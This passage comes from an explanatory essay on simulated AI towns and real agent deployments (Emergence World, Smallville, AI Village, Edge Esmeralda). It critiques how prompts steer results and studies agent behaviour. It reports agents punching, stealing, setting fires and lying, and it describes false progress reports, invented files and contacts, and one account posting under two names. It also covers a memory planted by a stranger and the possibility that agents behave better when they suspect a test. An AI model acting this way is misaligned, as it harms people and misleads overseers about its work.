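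| Grok | Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | 1.4% |
| Grok | Anvil | Capability architect | 0.2% |
| Grok | Genome | Agent scientist | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon | World explorer | 2.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Spark | Innovation leader | 0.1% |
| Claude | Kade | Risk researcher | 0.07% |
| Claude | Lovely | Community anchor | 0.0% |

Flora and Anchor ran on the same model, but Flora broke the rules thirteen times as often, so the model can't be the whole explanation. The role descriptions don't predict the differences very well either. Anchor's is the most combative of the ten, yet Anchor was the calmest of the three Gemini residents. Blackbox's behaviour matches its role better. The role includes the line "Take what you can", and Blackbox broke the rules at the highest rate of the three Grok residents.

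Some of these differences are based on very few events. Horizon's 2 percent comes from four violations in roughly 200 actions. Flora's figure is more reliable because it is based on 114 violations, but she and Mira were a couple in a long conflict with the rest of the town. Each attack went into the residents' memories and gave them a reason for the next one. A chance early quarrel could therefore explain part of the gap.

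The assignment of roles may matter too, because each role in the mixed town went to only one model. One of the two Claude residents is Lovely, whom the role description calls the city's "memory and conscience". Rerunning the town with the models shuffled among the roles would show how much of Claude's good record there came from its roles.

### What Emergence World's instructions encourage

Every resident's prompt lists ways to satisfy the need for influence. Residents can get proposals accepted, write for the blog or the public billboard, or "assert social dominance through physical interactions", for which the examples in brackets include punching and intimidating as well as kissing, flirting and hugging. The prompt's next sentence calls physical violence criminal. Akkil and colleagues later quote this passage as an example of a prohibition but leave out the bracketed examples, so a reader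 of the quotation wouldn't know that the designers had offered punching as a source of influence.

Punching is also much quicker than publishing a blog post, which has to get past the hidden reviewer, or winning seven votes for a proposal. A punch needs only one tool call and a neighbour within reach. But residents had peaceful options that were just as quick, since a hug has the same requirements and a billboard post doesn't need a neighbour. Low influence can't kill a resident, but when it becomes critically low, the software adds an emergency message to the prompt, as it does for any need.

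In another passage, the designers urge residents to use physical interactions, because people remember them better than words, and to show strong feelings through physical action. The passage's only examples are hugging, kissing and flirting, but a resident who strongly dislikes a neighbour could take the advice to include hostile acts.

Theft appears in a list of things residents can do with credits, after earning, spending and giving them. The entry describes stealing as illegal, risky and "not recommended", and warns that it may damage relationships "if you get caught". This reads more like advice to avoid a risk than a ban. The phrase "if you get caught" is also misleading because, according to the tool's description, the victim and anyone nearby will always know who did it.

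The description of the arson tool calls arson an extreme criminal act but makes an exception for a resident whose character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A resident with a grudge meets that condition. The first line of the prompt addresses the resident as an advanced AI agent, but the phrase "your character" suggests that the model is playing a part, so a model could reasonably treat arson as a decision about the plot of a story.

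Akkil and colleagues report that they explicitly prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and resource hoarding in the constitution, the system prompt and the tool descriptions, but the texts they published support only part of this claim.

| Act | Constitution | System prompt | Tool description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | No ban | Criminal, but also a source of influence | Punching is illegal |
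| Theft | No ban | Illegal and "not recommended" | A criminal act |
| Arson | No ban | Not mentioned | An extreme criminal act, with an exception for some characters |
| Deception | No ban | Not mentioned | No such tool |
| Hoarding | No ban | Not mentioned | No such tool |

The five articles of the constitution cover amendments, the duty to vote, the duty to contribute, changes of identity, and how residents earn credits. The third article comes closest to a ban. It makes residents accountable for the consequences of their actions and states that claims of progress without evidence are not recognised. Akkil and colleagues list this constitution alongside a separate "agent manifesto" in the project's public repository. The manifesto might contain more rules, but the published prompt never refers to it.

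The missing ban matters most for lying. Residents who falsely claimed to be poor deceived their neighbours, but they broke no rule in the published texts. Akkil and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They list deception among the prohibited acts, but define the category that includes it as questionable behaviour that breaks no explicit rule. The lies are still evidence about the models' honesty, but they are weaker evidence that residents disobeyed instructions.

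Some residents' role descriptions add further encouragement. Anchor is supposed to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontation as one suggested method. In the repository, Akkil and colleagues describe the same role much more gently, as one that "sparks honest debate". Mira is supposed to run trust tests and spread "strategic information". Blackbox is supposed to trade secrets, expose them or "weaponize" them.

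Some of the most admired behaviour follows the prompts just as closely. Under the third article, stagnation is a breach of the social contract and claims of discovery require proof. The Claude residents' tax on inaction and their rule about testable claims closely match these terms. The prompt also describes science as the town's richest calling. Kade's role includes betting publicly on predictions and publishing the results, and Lovely's is to preserve shared history. The research they did together in the mixed town, which included four predictions, fits these descriptions, as does Lovely's monument to the dead. Akkil and colleagues have some reason to call the research self-organised, since nobody told the two to work together or chose their subject, but the designers had asked for something very similar.

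### How much the instructions can explain

All five towns received the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain why the Gemini town had 683 crimes and the Claude town had none. They can help explain why there was any violence, because they offered punching as a source of influence. No one has published a run without that line, so we don't know whether the Gemini town would otherwise have had nearly as many crimes or far fewer.

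The effect of such a line also depends on the model. The GPT-5-mini residents had the same prompts and committed only two crimes, so the wording doesn't force residents to be violent. If removing the line halved the punches in the Gemini town and left the Claude town at zero, the punches that disappeared would have to be attributed to both the line and the model.

Akkil and colleagues explain that they included the three crime tools to create genuine moral dilemmas. This is reasonable, because agents in real jobs will also face rules that get in the way of their targets, and a test with no temptation would reveal very little. But if the purpose is to find out whether agents obey a ban, the ban should be unmistakable, and the terms of the arson tool arguably allow a resident to burn down a building out of revenge.

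The researchers published one run per town, always with the same ten characters, and they make no statistical claims about how the models rank. Of the cheaper models they used, only the Grok model is listed as "non-reasoning", meaning it answers without first working through the problem in text. This may be part of why the Grok town quickly became violent, and a Grok model that reasons first might not produce the same result. Every model also ran at its vendor's default temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, so comparing the models also means comparing those settings.

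The researchers used their own judgement to label how each town ended, with terms such as "collapse" or "shared hallucination with sustained conflict". They followed a rubric they describe as intentionally coarse, and they already knew which model was in which town. They plan to have a language model assign the labels in future and compare its choices with their own. The counts of punches, thefts and fires don't depend on these labels and are much firmer evidence.

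### How often prompts steer results

Many other simulations give their residents strong hints, as Emergence World does. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) audits 576 simulations from 350 papers. It is the source of the figure on restrictive prompts that 虎嗅网 reported.

The name stands for six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with each other and remember what happened. Researchers should control the agents as little as possible, keep them unaware of what the study is testing, and compare the results with real human data. Most simulations met the first three requirements, but only 46.7 percent met the requirement for minimal control, 37.7 percent for unawareness and 36.1 percent for comparison with real data. Of the 576, 14 met all six. These rates are probably too high, because the audit left out cases where a paper didn't publish enough to judge.

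To test unawareness, the researchers gave six recent models the instructions from each simulation and asked what the study was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2 percent of cases. They did best with classic games from economics, and recognised about 95 percent of the studies in which agents bargain over how to divide something. In an earlier sample of 39 papers, older models were correct in only 50.8 percent of cases. The researchers attribute the increase to more capable models, but the two samples contained different studies, which could explain part of it.

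The same six models judged whether the prompts steered the agents towards the expected result. On average they flagged 50.6 percent, but they disagreed widely. GPT-5.6-Terra flagged 72 percent of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27 percent. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often the two judges agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. The result is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average here was 0.49. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, that means the models and humans agreed in about three cases out of four. The models also tended to flag ordinary personality descriptions, which the human judges accepted as part of giving agents varied profiles. "About half" is therefore a reasonable estimate but not a precise one.

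The researchers then reran five published experiments with the steering or the giveaway clues removed.

| Experiment | Change in the rerun | Original design | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believed it at the end | 33% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents had personalities and learned about relationships by talking | 61% of groups balanced | 34% |
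| Telephone game | No instruction to be accurate | Messages changed slowly | Messages changed faster |
| Following the crowd | Conversation replaced a count of others' answers | More agents switched | Odds of switching about a third lower |
| Choosing friends | Conversation replaced a count of each agent's friends | A few very popular agents | Much the same |

In the fake-news experiment, the original prompt told agents to favour information that matched their existing beliefs, because humans do. The agents repeated this instruction in their reasoning and endorsed the story. When this instruction was removed, they often asked for independent verification. When the story was about hurricanes at the equator, they used basic geography to reject it, and in nearly every run all thirty agents disbelieved it within five rounds. In this case, the model's knowledge influenced the outcome more than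 the character or the social pressure did.

The experiment on groups of three tests psychologist Fritz Heider's 1946 theory that friendships tend towards balance. A group is balanced if, for example, all three are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. When the prompt listed who liked whom, agents named Heider's theory in their reasoning and then acted as it predicts. Without the list, an agent who had befriended two agents who disliked each other would typically remark on the awkwardness and stay friends with both. This is much like Isabella's reluctance to say no, although the model and setting were different.

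The researchers also added their changes to this experiment step by step. Having agents interact made almost no difference. The share of balanced groups fell by 14 percentage points with varied personalities and by 26 points with the theory hidden. The full redesign also produced a 26-point drop from the original, so each step probably kept the earlier changes. In that case, varying the personalities and hiding the theory each account for about half of the drop.

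The rerun of the experiment on following the crowd is harder to interpret. In the original, a prompt might state that ten other agents had chosen a certain answer. In the rerun, agents argued for that answer in a short conversation. Fewer agents switched to it, but that may be because a short conversation puts less pressure on an agent than being told that ten others chose the answer.

The rerun reproduced one result, that when agents choose friends, a few become far more popular than the rest. The distribution is close to a power law, with the share of agents who have k friends roughly proportional to k^(−α). The exponent α was 1.90 in the original design and 2.13 in the rerun, a difference well within the margin of error. Agents with twice as many friends were about 3.7 times rarer in the original and 4.4 times rarer in the rerun. The rerun is more convincing than the original because it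 produced this pattern without showing agents how popular anyone was.

The summary of *The PIMMUR Principles* describes effects that "often vanish or reverse", which somewhat overstates the results for these five. Three effects shrank, copying in the telephone game became less faithful, and the fifth effect held. None clearly reversed. The researchers also chose experiments that had already failed one of the requirements, so the results don't show how many of the other 571 simulations would change.

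Ten of the audited simulations were open-ended agent societies, the category closest to simulated towns. Judging by the percentages, eight of these had published enough to assess. Models failed to guess the purpose of seven of the eight, but the prompts steered the agents in five of them. Models are probably less likely to guess the purpose of a town because it has no single hypothesis. But a town still needs many written instructions about how residents should live, and any of these can suggest the result.

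The audit counts an instruction as steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. In Emergence World, the designers could delete the bracketed text that lists punching and intimidating, or the exception for vengeful arsonists, and the simulation would still run. The fake-news rerun also included a version with the opposite instruction. A town's designers could do the same by stating plainly that violence lowers influence.

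The audit's requirements apply only to claims about human society, not to studies of how AI agents behave. But a company that wants to know whether an agent is prone to violence still needs to distinguish that from the agent's tendency to follow hints.

### Residents that suspect a simulation

Antena 3 reports that a group of Emergence World's residents apparently began to realise that they might be in a simulation, but gives no source. Akkil and colleagues report that Mira started to treat the human operators as experimental subjects and tested whether her billboard posts could influence what they thought. They also report that other residents learned that there were other "worlds" and tried to interact with them. The company presents this as an awareness of the simulation's limits that nobody had explicitly programmed.

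Most of this was already in the residents' prompt, which introduces each one as an AI agent in an "agent civilization", names the model that powers its "brain", and mentions secrets to uncover in Emergence World "and beyond". Mira's role is to run social experiments that influence behaviour, so extending them to the people watching was a small step. Residents could also search the internet, where the company advertises its parallel worlds. Neither publication describes how residents learned about these worlds, but they may have looked them up.

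A separate instruction bars residents from mentioning their tools, inner workings or personality settings in speech or thought, which probably reduces how much awareness of the simulation appears in the logs. A resident that has worked out a good deal about its situation might therefore say little about it, so counting remarks about simulations could understate how common such awareness is.

Suspicion could make a resident behave worse or better. A resident that regards the town as a game may set fires because nobody real can get hurt. One that suspects a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. The recognition rates in *The PIMMUR Principles* don't show how often this happens, because the researchers asked the models directly what each study was about. A model that can answer when asked won't necessarily raise the question on its own during a long run. The agents that named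 Heider's theory did so, but their instructions closely resembled a textbook example.

Researchers could vary what residents are told about their town. One prompt could describe the town as a simulation, another could describe it as a real online service, and a third could leave this unspecified. For experiments modelled on famous studies, the audit suggests using models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, which its makers describe as a language model from 1930. Heider's theory can't be in such a model's training data, so if its agents still sorted themselves into friends and shared enemies, they wouldn't be copying the theory.

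## What happens when people join the town?

A user must tell the software who is asking before questioning John Lin, the Smallville shopkeeper. In an example from Park and colleagues, a user posed as a news reporter and asked who was running for office. John answered that he, Yuriko and Tom had discussed Sam Moore and had all agreed to vote for him. A reporter who spoke only to John would have no reason to doubt this, but it may not be true. In another conversation in the paper, Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam and finds him out of touch. The two conversations might come from different runs, or Tom might have changed his mind.

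A user can also speak as a resident's "inner voice", which makes the model more likely to treat the words as an order. When a user told John in this way that he was going to run against Sam, John decided to run and told his wife and son. John's description includes an interest in local politics but no wish to hold office. Anyone who later studied the town without knowing about the command would see a contested election that seemed unscripted.

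Users can influence residents without speaking to them, by changing the state of objects around them. Isabella's burning stove is one example. If a user sets her shower to "leaking water" as she enters the bathroom, she fetches tools from the living room and tries to fix it.

A user can also enter the town as a character, either by taking over a resident or by arriving as a visitor with no past there. Park and colleagues report that residents treat this character like any other neighbour. They notice it, start conversations with it, and form opinions of it based on what they remember it doing.

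The residents treat everyone alike because the server describes a character's actions the same way whether a person or a model controls the character. To make residents treat people differently, the designers would have to state in the prompt who controls each character. Without that information, if a user plays Isabella for an hour and promises a neighbour a job, the software records the promise in the neighbour's memory as Isabella's. It also records a resident's own actions, so the promise will probably be in Isabella's memory too when a model plays her afterwards.

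Park and colleagues recommend that residents tell people they are computer programs, but a Smallville resident doesn't know which characters are people. This does little harm when the town has only one user, but when several people are playing, they can't tell each other from the residents either unless the software labels them.

### Towns open to the public

AI Town, an open-source project from Andreessen Horowitz, gave these controls to anyone who could run the code. The *AI Town* project page describes it as a starter kit that could grow into a large multiplayer game. A few weeks after the 2023 launch, Macartney announced in *AI Town v2* that people could walk around the town and invite residents to chat, or receive invitations from them. The owner of a town can also edit a resident's name and identity while the town is running, which immediately changes the resident's conversations.

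Macartney says the developers had fun planting rumours, which spread among the residents and came up in later conversations with other people. He gives no numbers, so we don't know how many rumours died out. But his account shows that what one visitor tells a resident can reach another visitor, who may not know where it came from.

Commercial games with such characters have developed more slowly than the enthusiasm of 2023 suggested. a16z's essay *The Neverending Game* describes a demonstration by Convai and NVIDIA in which a player talks aloud with a ramen chef, whose words and facial expressions the software generates on the spot. The essay lists the models' biases and the cost of running a large simulation around the clock among the obstacles to a fully generative version of *The Sims*. Cost is a much smaller obstacle now. Altera built its *Minecraft* agents to play alongside people, but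 its experiments on jobs, taxes and religion involved only agents.

There is little evidence about what it is like to play in such a town. The people who rated Smallville's residents and the Pompeii dinner party only watched recordings. They could judge whether a character was believable, but no character remembered them, lied to them or asked them to come back. Two projects with real consequences provide more evidence, although neither is a game or a controlled study.

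### Watching agents do real tasks

The agents in the AI Village work on real projects in public and go by the names of their models rather than playing invented characters. Each has internet access and an email account, and the organisers usually set a new goal every Monday. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) reports that the project began with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 running for eight. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists early results, including $2,000 raised for charity and an event in a park that 23 people attended.

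From April to August 2025, anyone watching the AI Village could post in the agents' chat. According to the organisers' FAQ, viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. The help was valuable because the early agents were so bad at using a computer that they got almost nowhere alone. But AI Digest reported in its summary of one week that the agents couldn't reliably tell helpful viewers from pranksters without guidance. That week, one agent took a break to watch cat videos because a viewer suggested it.

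The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a podcast interview with the project's founder, Adam Binksmith, mentions that the agents kept track of which visitors were trustworthy. The organisers nevertheless closed the chat once the agents could manage by themselves, to be confident that any strategy was the agents' own. The organisers now send one to four steering messages in a typical week. Strangers can still email the agents, though the agents often ignore their inboxes.

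### A village where everyone had an agent

Edge Esmeralda is a temporary community in Healdsburg, California, where several hundred people come and go over a month of talks, meals and shared projects. In June 2026 the organisers offered participants a personal agent, and 239 agents took part. The organisers describe the experiment in Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*. Participants talked to their agents through the messaging app Telegram. The agents could read the village calendar, sign their owners up for events and negotiate with each other over introductions.

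These agents spoke for people who would meet each other at dinner, so an agent's behavior could affect its owner's reputation, unlike in AI Village, where agents have no such owners. In its announcement, Edge Esmeralda (2026) drew a similar contrast with Smallville, whose residents did not represent real people.

Introductions began with participants telling their agents what they wanted, such as a co-founder, a buyer for a spare bottle of milk or a new home for an 85-pound dog. Participants made 505 such requests. The matching service, Index Network, found 9,688 possible connections, and the agents of the people involved discussed whether an introduction made sense. An agent could ask a question, request evidence, suggest a better reason to meet, or refuse. Participants saw only 572 proposals, about 6 percent of the possible connections, and accepted 147 of them, about a quarter.

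The agents decided much faster than their owners. Of 11,593 negotiations, 82 percent ended within two exchanges. Negotiations for connections that people later accepted took a median of 4.9 seconds, while the median time from finding a match to both people agreeing was 20 hours.

An accepted introduction meant only that the people began chatting. The summary at the top of 虎嗅网's article describes the 147 accepted introductions as real-life meetings, which the figures don't support. Some people did meet, though. On 8 June one of the organisers overheard a participant tell another, "Hey, my Hermes said I should talk to you." Hermes is the software behind the agents. If every accepted introduction involved two people, participants with an agent averaged about 1.2 introductions each in the month.

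Edge Esmeralda's organisers had planned to investigate whether the agents caused people to make more acquaintances. Before the village opened, they predicted that people with active agents would make more new connections than people with dormant ones, but the July report doesn't compare the two groups. Some of the 147 pairs would probably have started talking anyway, because sociable people who spend weeks in the same small town often meet.

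The organisers' account fits another prediction, that people would hand over practical chores sooner than relationships. Participants started by asking where dinner was, whether they had signed up for a talk and how to check in a bicycle. They sent 4,866 messages, or about 20 per agent. The agents processed 17.5 billion tokens, about 3.6 million per human message, so most of the computing went into work that the owners didn't directly see.

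Agents also spent money on their owners' behalf. Participants used a system called Simocracy to create 82 personas, each with its own values and style of speaking, to divide a $10,000 community fund. In each of ten rounds, every participating persona estimated how much extra value a proposal would produce at different levels of funding, and an optimiser used the estimates to allocate $1,000. The money went to items including filament for 3D printers, a sauna and a bucket hat made from old fishing nets. One owner said the persona voted much as they would have, and another corrected a vote. But the owners didn't confirm the final allocation before the software recorded it, so the experiment can't show how many would have agreed to it.

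Some agents were wrong about the people they represented. An early tester complained that the agent had summarised them using information they didn't recognise. Other agents credited their owners with ideas the owners had never had. In Healdsburg, an invented biography could determine whom a real person met, whereas in a simulated town it spoils a character, as when Yuriko's neighbour was described as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*.

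The agents could also cause problems collectively when each did what its owner wanted. They used up the village's shared credits for running the models. Ivan Vendrov, who advised on the research, got messages from four or five people after a single talk, and arranging to meet them became a chore. An agent helps its owner by finding another promising contact, but that contact also has to make time to meet.

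### What agents pass on about people

When John told the reporter that he would vote for Sam, he also revealed how two of his friends planned to vote. The scores that Smallville's software uses to pick memories don't reflect whether someone spoke in confidence. Unless the model infers from the wording that a remark is private, a resident will repeat it to anyone who asks a relevant question.

The California agents had more sensitive information. About 4 percent of participants' wishes touched on matters such as grief, identity or spiritual seeking, and 虎嗅网 counts about 35 requests related to dating. Index Network offered an incognito mode for sensitive wishes. In the second week, the organisers also encouraged participants to have their usual chatbot write down what it knew about them, and to give this to their village agent after removing anything they didn't want to share.

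This editing gave participants control over what their own agent knew, but less control over what it told another agent that asked for evidence. Around twenty people wrote rules for how their agents should negotiate, without the organisers suggesting it. If each rule-writer had one agent, more than nine in ten agents relied on the default behaviour. Setup slides from Edge City, the company that runs the village, show each agent in its own container, connected to a shared directory and a service that compares participants' interests. Separate containers don't solve the problem, because information leaves the container whenever the agent talks.

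The same route produced one of the month's successes. A participant told an agent that they would love a trip to the coast, an hour's drive away. The agent mentioned this in one-to-one chats with other agents, one of which told its owner, a stranger to the participant, who posted the idea in the village's Telegram group. Everyone was pleased with the result, but a remark about a failing marriage could have spread the same way.

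Agents also disagreed about what they could do with other people's words. 虎嗅网 reports that on 18 June an agent called PoolParty proposed packaging discussions from the agents' public forum as content to sell, including transcripts, the main arguments and the people involved. Other agents objected that this would turn a community's conversation into a product, and they argued for several rounds. The posts were already public, but the people named in them hadn't agreed to appear in something for sale.

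The organisers don't say how often an agent revealed something its owner would have kept private. Owners would find it hard to count such cases themselves, because they would normally never hear about a negotiation that ended in five seconds without an introduction.

### Planting false memories

Park and colleagues warned in 2023 that a visitor might use a carefully constructed conversation to convince a resident of an event that never happened. They called this memory hacking and left it for others to test. The danger is greatest when the record doesn't show who made the false statement, because it then appears in later prompts like any other memory.

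AI Village agents are especially exposed because they write their own memories. After every 40 actions, the software prompts an agent to write down what to keep, and the agent has to shorten its notes when they get too long. Kozobarich points out that after enough rounds, the notes can keep a conclusion but lose the doubts that came with it.

In November 2025 a stranger tested this, perhaps as a joke. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes how the stranger messaged Claude Opus 4.5, then the newest agent in the village, that it was vital to remember a line by the poet W. B. Yeats because it would be important soon. The agent recognised the poem, said it was intrigued, and added a section marked "CRITICAL" to its memory. The line was harmless, and the stranger hadn't tried to plant a false event, but an unknown person had made a message one of the agent's highest priorities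 merely by calling it important.

Davis then left a comment on Opus 4.5's blog asking whether its training to follow instructions made it too gullible for long tasks, and Opus 4.5 replied. Another agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, looked for the comment on its own blog by mistake, didn't find it, and announced in the chat that it didn't exist. Opus 4.5 checked, misread the website's comment display, and concluded that it had imagined its own reply. It posted a second reply and wrote an essay on gullibility that repeated the error. A reader told it that both replies were there, and it corrected itself in the chat about an hour after Sonnet's announcement.

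In this case a visitor corrected the error, but correction doesn't always work so well. Earlier in 2025 the agents planning the park event came to believe that they had compiled a contact list of 93 people. AI Digest reports that the list had never existed and that the belief had spread through the agents' memories. Several viewers told them so, but the agents still spent hours searching for the file, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there. By then, every agent could find support for the story in its own notes and in what the others said. The agents had invented this memory themselves, but someone trying to remove a planted one would face the same problem.

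These are single incidents with models that are at least a year old. Newer models may well be harder to fool with a message as crude as the one about Yeats. But the second run of Emergence World suggests that the weakness hasn't disappeared, since some residents recognised a phishing message as a scam and followed it anyway. A safer memory would at least record the source of each claim, so that "a stranger says this is vital" can't turn into "this is vital". The California organisers drew a similar conclusion from the invented biography, arguing that people need to see what an agent believes about them, where the belief came from and how to correct it.

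### Attachment and generated feelings

Park and colleagues expected some users to become attached to residents, or to rely on them too much, even though those users knew the residents were software. Some builders found the resemblance to companionship appealing. AI Town grew out of a companion app by Yoko Li, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Why a16z Built a Town for AI People*. In California, a participant built a shared visual world inhabited by villagers based on people's persona files. One feature let an agent send its owner a selfie from that world.

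One participant quoted in the California report wrote "I kinda love my SimAgent" about the persona that voted for them, adding that she was snarky and hard-nosed. The same person corrected one of her votes, so fondness didn't prevent oversight here. The report doesn't measure this kind of affection. To learn whether people become dependent, researchers would have to ask them the same questions before, during and after a long stay. The organisers announced surveys for the start and end of the month, but the July report gives no results from them.

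Many more people have read about the towns than have visited one, and writers often treat the residents' words as evidence of an inner life. IBTimes UK's *'AI Town'* says the residents have "a degree of free will". A Chinese feature, 虎嗅网's *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭。* (2026), compares Mira's vote for her own removal with Albert Camus's question of whether life is worth living. The comparison hardly fits, because according to 虎嗅网's later article, the vote passed four to one and also expelled Flora, over her objection.

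Nagle's *The Great AI Experiment* shows how easily a careful reader can overinterpret the residents' behavior. He notes that the residents of Emergence World weren't independent beings revealing their true nature, and that the results depend on the incentives the designers chose. A few paragraphs later, after describing how Claude residents wrote their own laws, he asks whether this is the beginning of self-awareness. The laws are weak evidence for that, because the town rewards accepted proposals.

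A more affecting case came from the AI Village, where Gemini 2.5 Pro posted that its virtual machine was failing and that it was "completely isolated", and asked anyone reading to help. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* calls Gemini a catastrophiser and quotes the post alongside plainly false claims by other agents. Claude Opus 4.1 reported good progress in a game of mahjong solitaire when it had only clicked on tiles that didn't match, and o3 planned to use contacts from a "personal alumni Slack" that it didn't have.

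These errors are a reason for caution about the plea. A viewer can check a claim about tiles against the screen, and can check whether a machine is failing, but has no similar way to check a claim of despair. A model that invents a group of old classmates because they fit the sentence could express loneliness for the same reason. The words alone therefore can't settle whether the models feel anything.

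### Disclosure, declarations of love and logs

To guard against these dangers, the 2023 paper proposed that residents disclose that they are software, that they not return a user's declaration of love, and that platforms log the model's inputs and outputs.

Agents in the AI Village have followed the first of these at least some of the time. Simon Willison, a programmer who investigated the agents' emails on his blog, reproduces a thank-you note from GPT-5.2 to The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches computing skills to researchers. The note named the AI Village project and was signed with the model's name, so nobody reading it would have mistaken the sender for a person. It also said that no reply was needed. Even with disclosure, not everyone welcomed the agents' gratitude. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agents Unsolicited Act of Kindness* that Rob Pike, a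 designer of the Go programming language, responded to an unsolicited email of this kind with a furious, swearing public post.

The organisers have since required agents to get approval before contacting a person who hasn't written to them first. The agent submits the recipient and the text, and the organisers approve only messages that should be of substantial value to the recipient. They introduced the rule because agents often overestimated that value or failed to consider it.

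Disclosure also requires knowing which agent is speaking. On 13 June, an agent called FollowtheFlowers responded to a proposal on the California agents' forum, and then one called Agent Plaza 03 joined in. 虎嗅网 reports that account records showed both posts came from the same account. This might have been an attempt to make a position look more popular, or just an agent using two names. Either way, readers saw one participant as two. World, a partner of the village, offered proof that a real person stood behind an agent, but this wouldn't stop that person's agent from posting under two names.

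The rule about love is harder to apply in a town than in a chat window. Emergence World's prompt encourages residents to flirt with their neighbours. If a person joined that town the way users joined Smallville, nothing would identify them to the model as human, so it would have no reason to make an exception. So a designer who wants residents to turn down human admirers has to tell the model which characters are human, and give up the equal treatment that made Smallville's visitors feel like part of the town. Park and colleagues proposed the rule without testing it.

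Logs have worked best so far. Davis could reconstruct the confusion over the missing comment almost minute by minute, and account records exposed the two names on the forum. In both cases people discovered the problem afterwards, which fits Park and colleagues' view that logging could discourage misuse but not directly prevent it. Agents benefit less from their own records. AI Village agents can search the project's history, but Kozobarich finds that they write long guides and lists of lessons, don't return to them, and then learn the same lessons again.

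A full log also includes everything people told their agents. AI Digest has opened more than a year of AI Village transcripts to researchers, but those mostly record agents at work. A comparable log from Healdsburg would include the wishes about grief and dating. Edge Esmeralda promised to publish an anonymised dataset by September 2026, but removing names protects people only a little in a community of a few hundred, where everyone may know, for example, who was trying to find a home for an 85-pound dog.

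## Do residents behave like real people?

Park and colleagues had people rank Smallville's residents by believability, but residents such as Isabella are fictional, so nobody could check their answers against a real person's. To show that a simulated person matches a real one, a researcher has to predict what the real person will say or do, then check the prediction. Showing that a simulated town matches a real community requires predicting what happens between people, such as how far a rumour spreads.

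Good predictions about individuals don't guarantee good predictions about a group. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. The whole crowd riots. But if the person who needed one rioter needs two instead, only the first person riots. A survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) names this general problem in its title.

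### Predicting 1,052 people

The best evidence about individuals comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study that several of Smallville's designers ran with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each participant for roughly two hours about their life story and their views on society. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

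To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript, survey answers or both into a prompt and had a model answer as that person. They withheld the survey answers the model had to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. They have since revised the paper and rerun the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

People don't always agree with themselves. Participants gave the same survey answer two weeks later only 79.5 percent of the time, which makes a sensible ceiling. A sensible floor is the score for giving everyone the sample's most common answer, which takes no knowledge of the individual. What a simulation adds is the distance it covers between the two:

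share of the gap closed = (simulation − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The personality and game figures below are average errors, so lower is better, and their floor comes from predicting the average for everyone.

| Measure | Floor | Demographics only | Interview | Interview and surveys | Ceiling | Gap closed by interview and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers (accuracy) | 59.3% | 60.4% | 69.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 67% |
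| Personality (error) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Economic games (error) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 | Below zero |

A simulation given only details such as age, race and politics scored barely above the floor on the survey. The interview closed half the gap. The interview didn't need to be long, since accuracy fell only to 67.1 percent when the researchers removed a random 80 percent of the transcript.

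The study is better known for an earlier figure, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) gives as 85 percent. Agents built from the interviews matched participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as participants reproduced their own. The revised figures are 87 percent for interviews alone and 92 percent for interviews and surveys together. These ratios are less impressive than they sound, because always choosing the most common answer would score 75 percent.

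In the games, participants made decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger or put into a common pot. No version of the simulation did meaningfully better than guessing the average, and the model leaned too far towards the choices that earn the most. The participants' own two sets of choices had a correlation of 0.90, so their behavior was consistent enough to predict. This is a serious weakness for simulated towns, because stealing credits or paying a tax is more like playing these games than answering a survey.

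Outsiders can't fully repeat the study because the interviews are private. Four of the researchers also have a financial stake in Simile, the forecasting company, although they collected the data before it existed. The nearest thing to a follow-up is *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), which uses no interviews and predicts groups instead of individuals. Its method correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for a statistical model based on demographics.

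Its advantage was smaller when it had to predict how a group's answers divide among the options. The study measures this error with total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|,

where p_i is the predicted share of people choosing option i and q_i is the real share. The result is the fraction of answers that would have to change for the two to match. On questions held back from training, the simulation's error was 0.045, while using the national figure for every group gave 0.056. All the simulated detail therefore put about one more answer in a hundred in the right place.

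### Predicting what a group does

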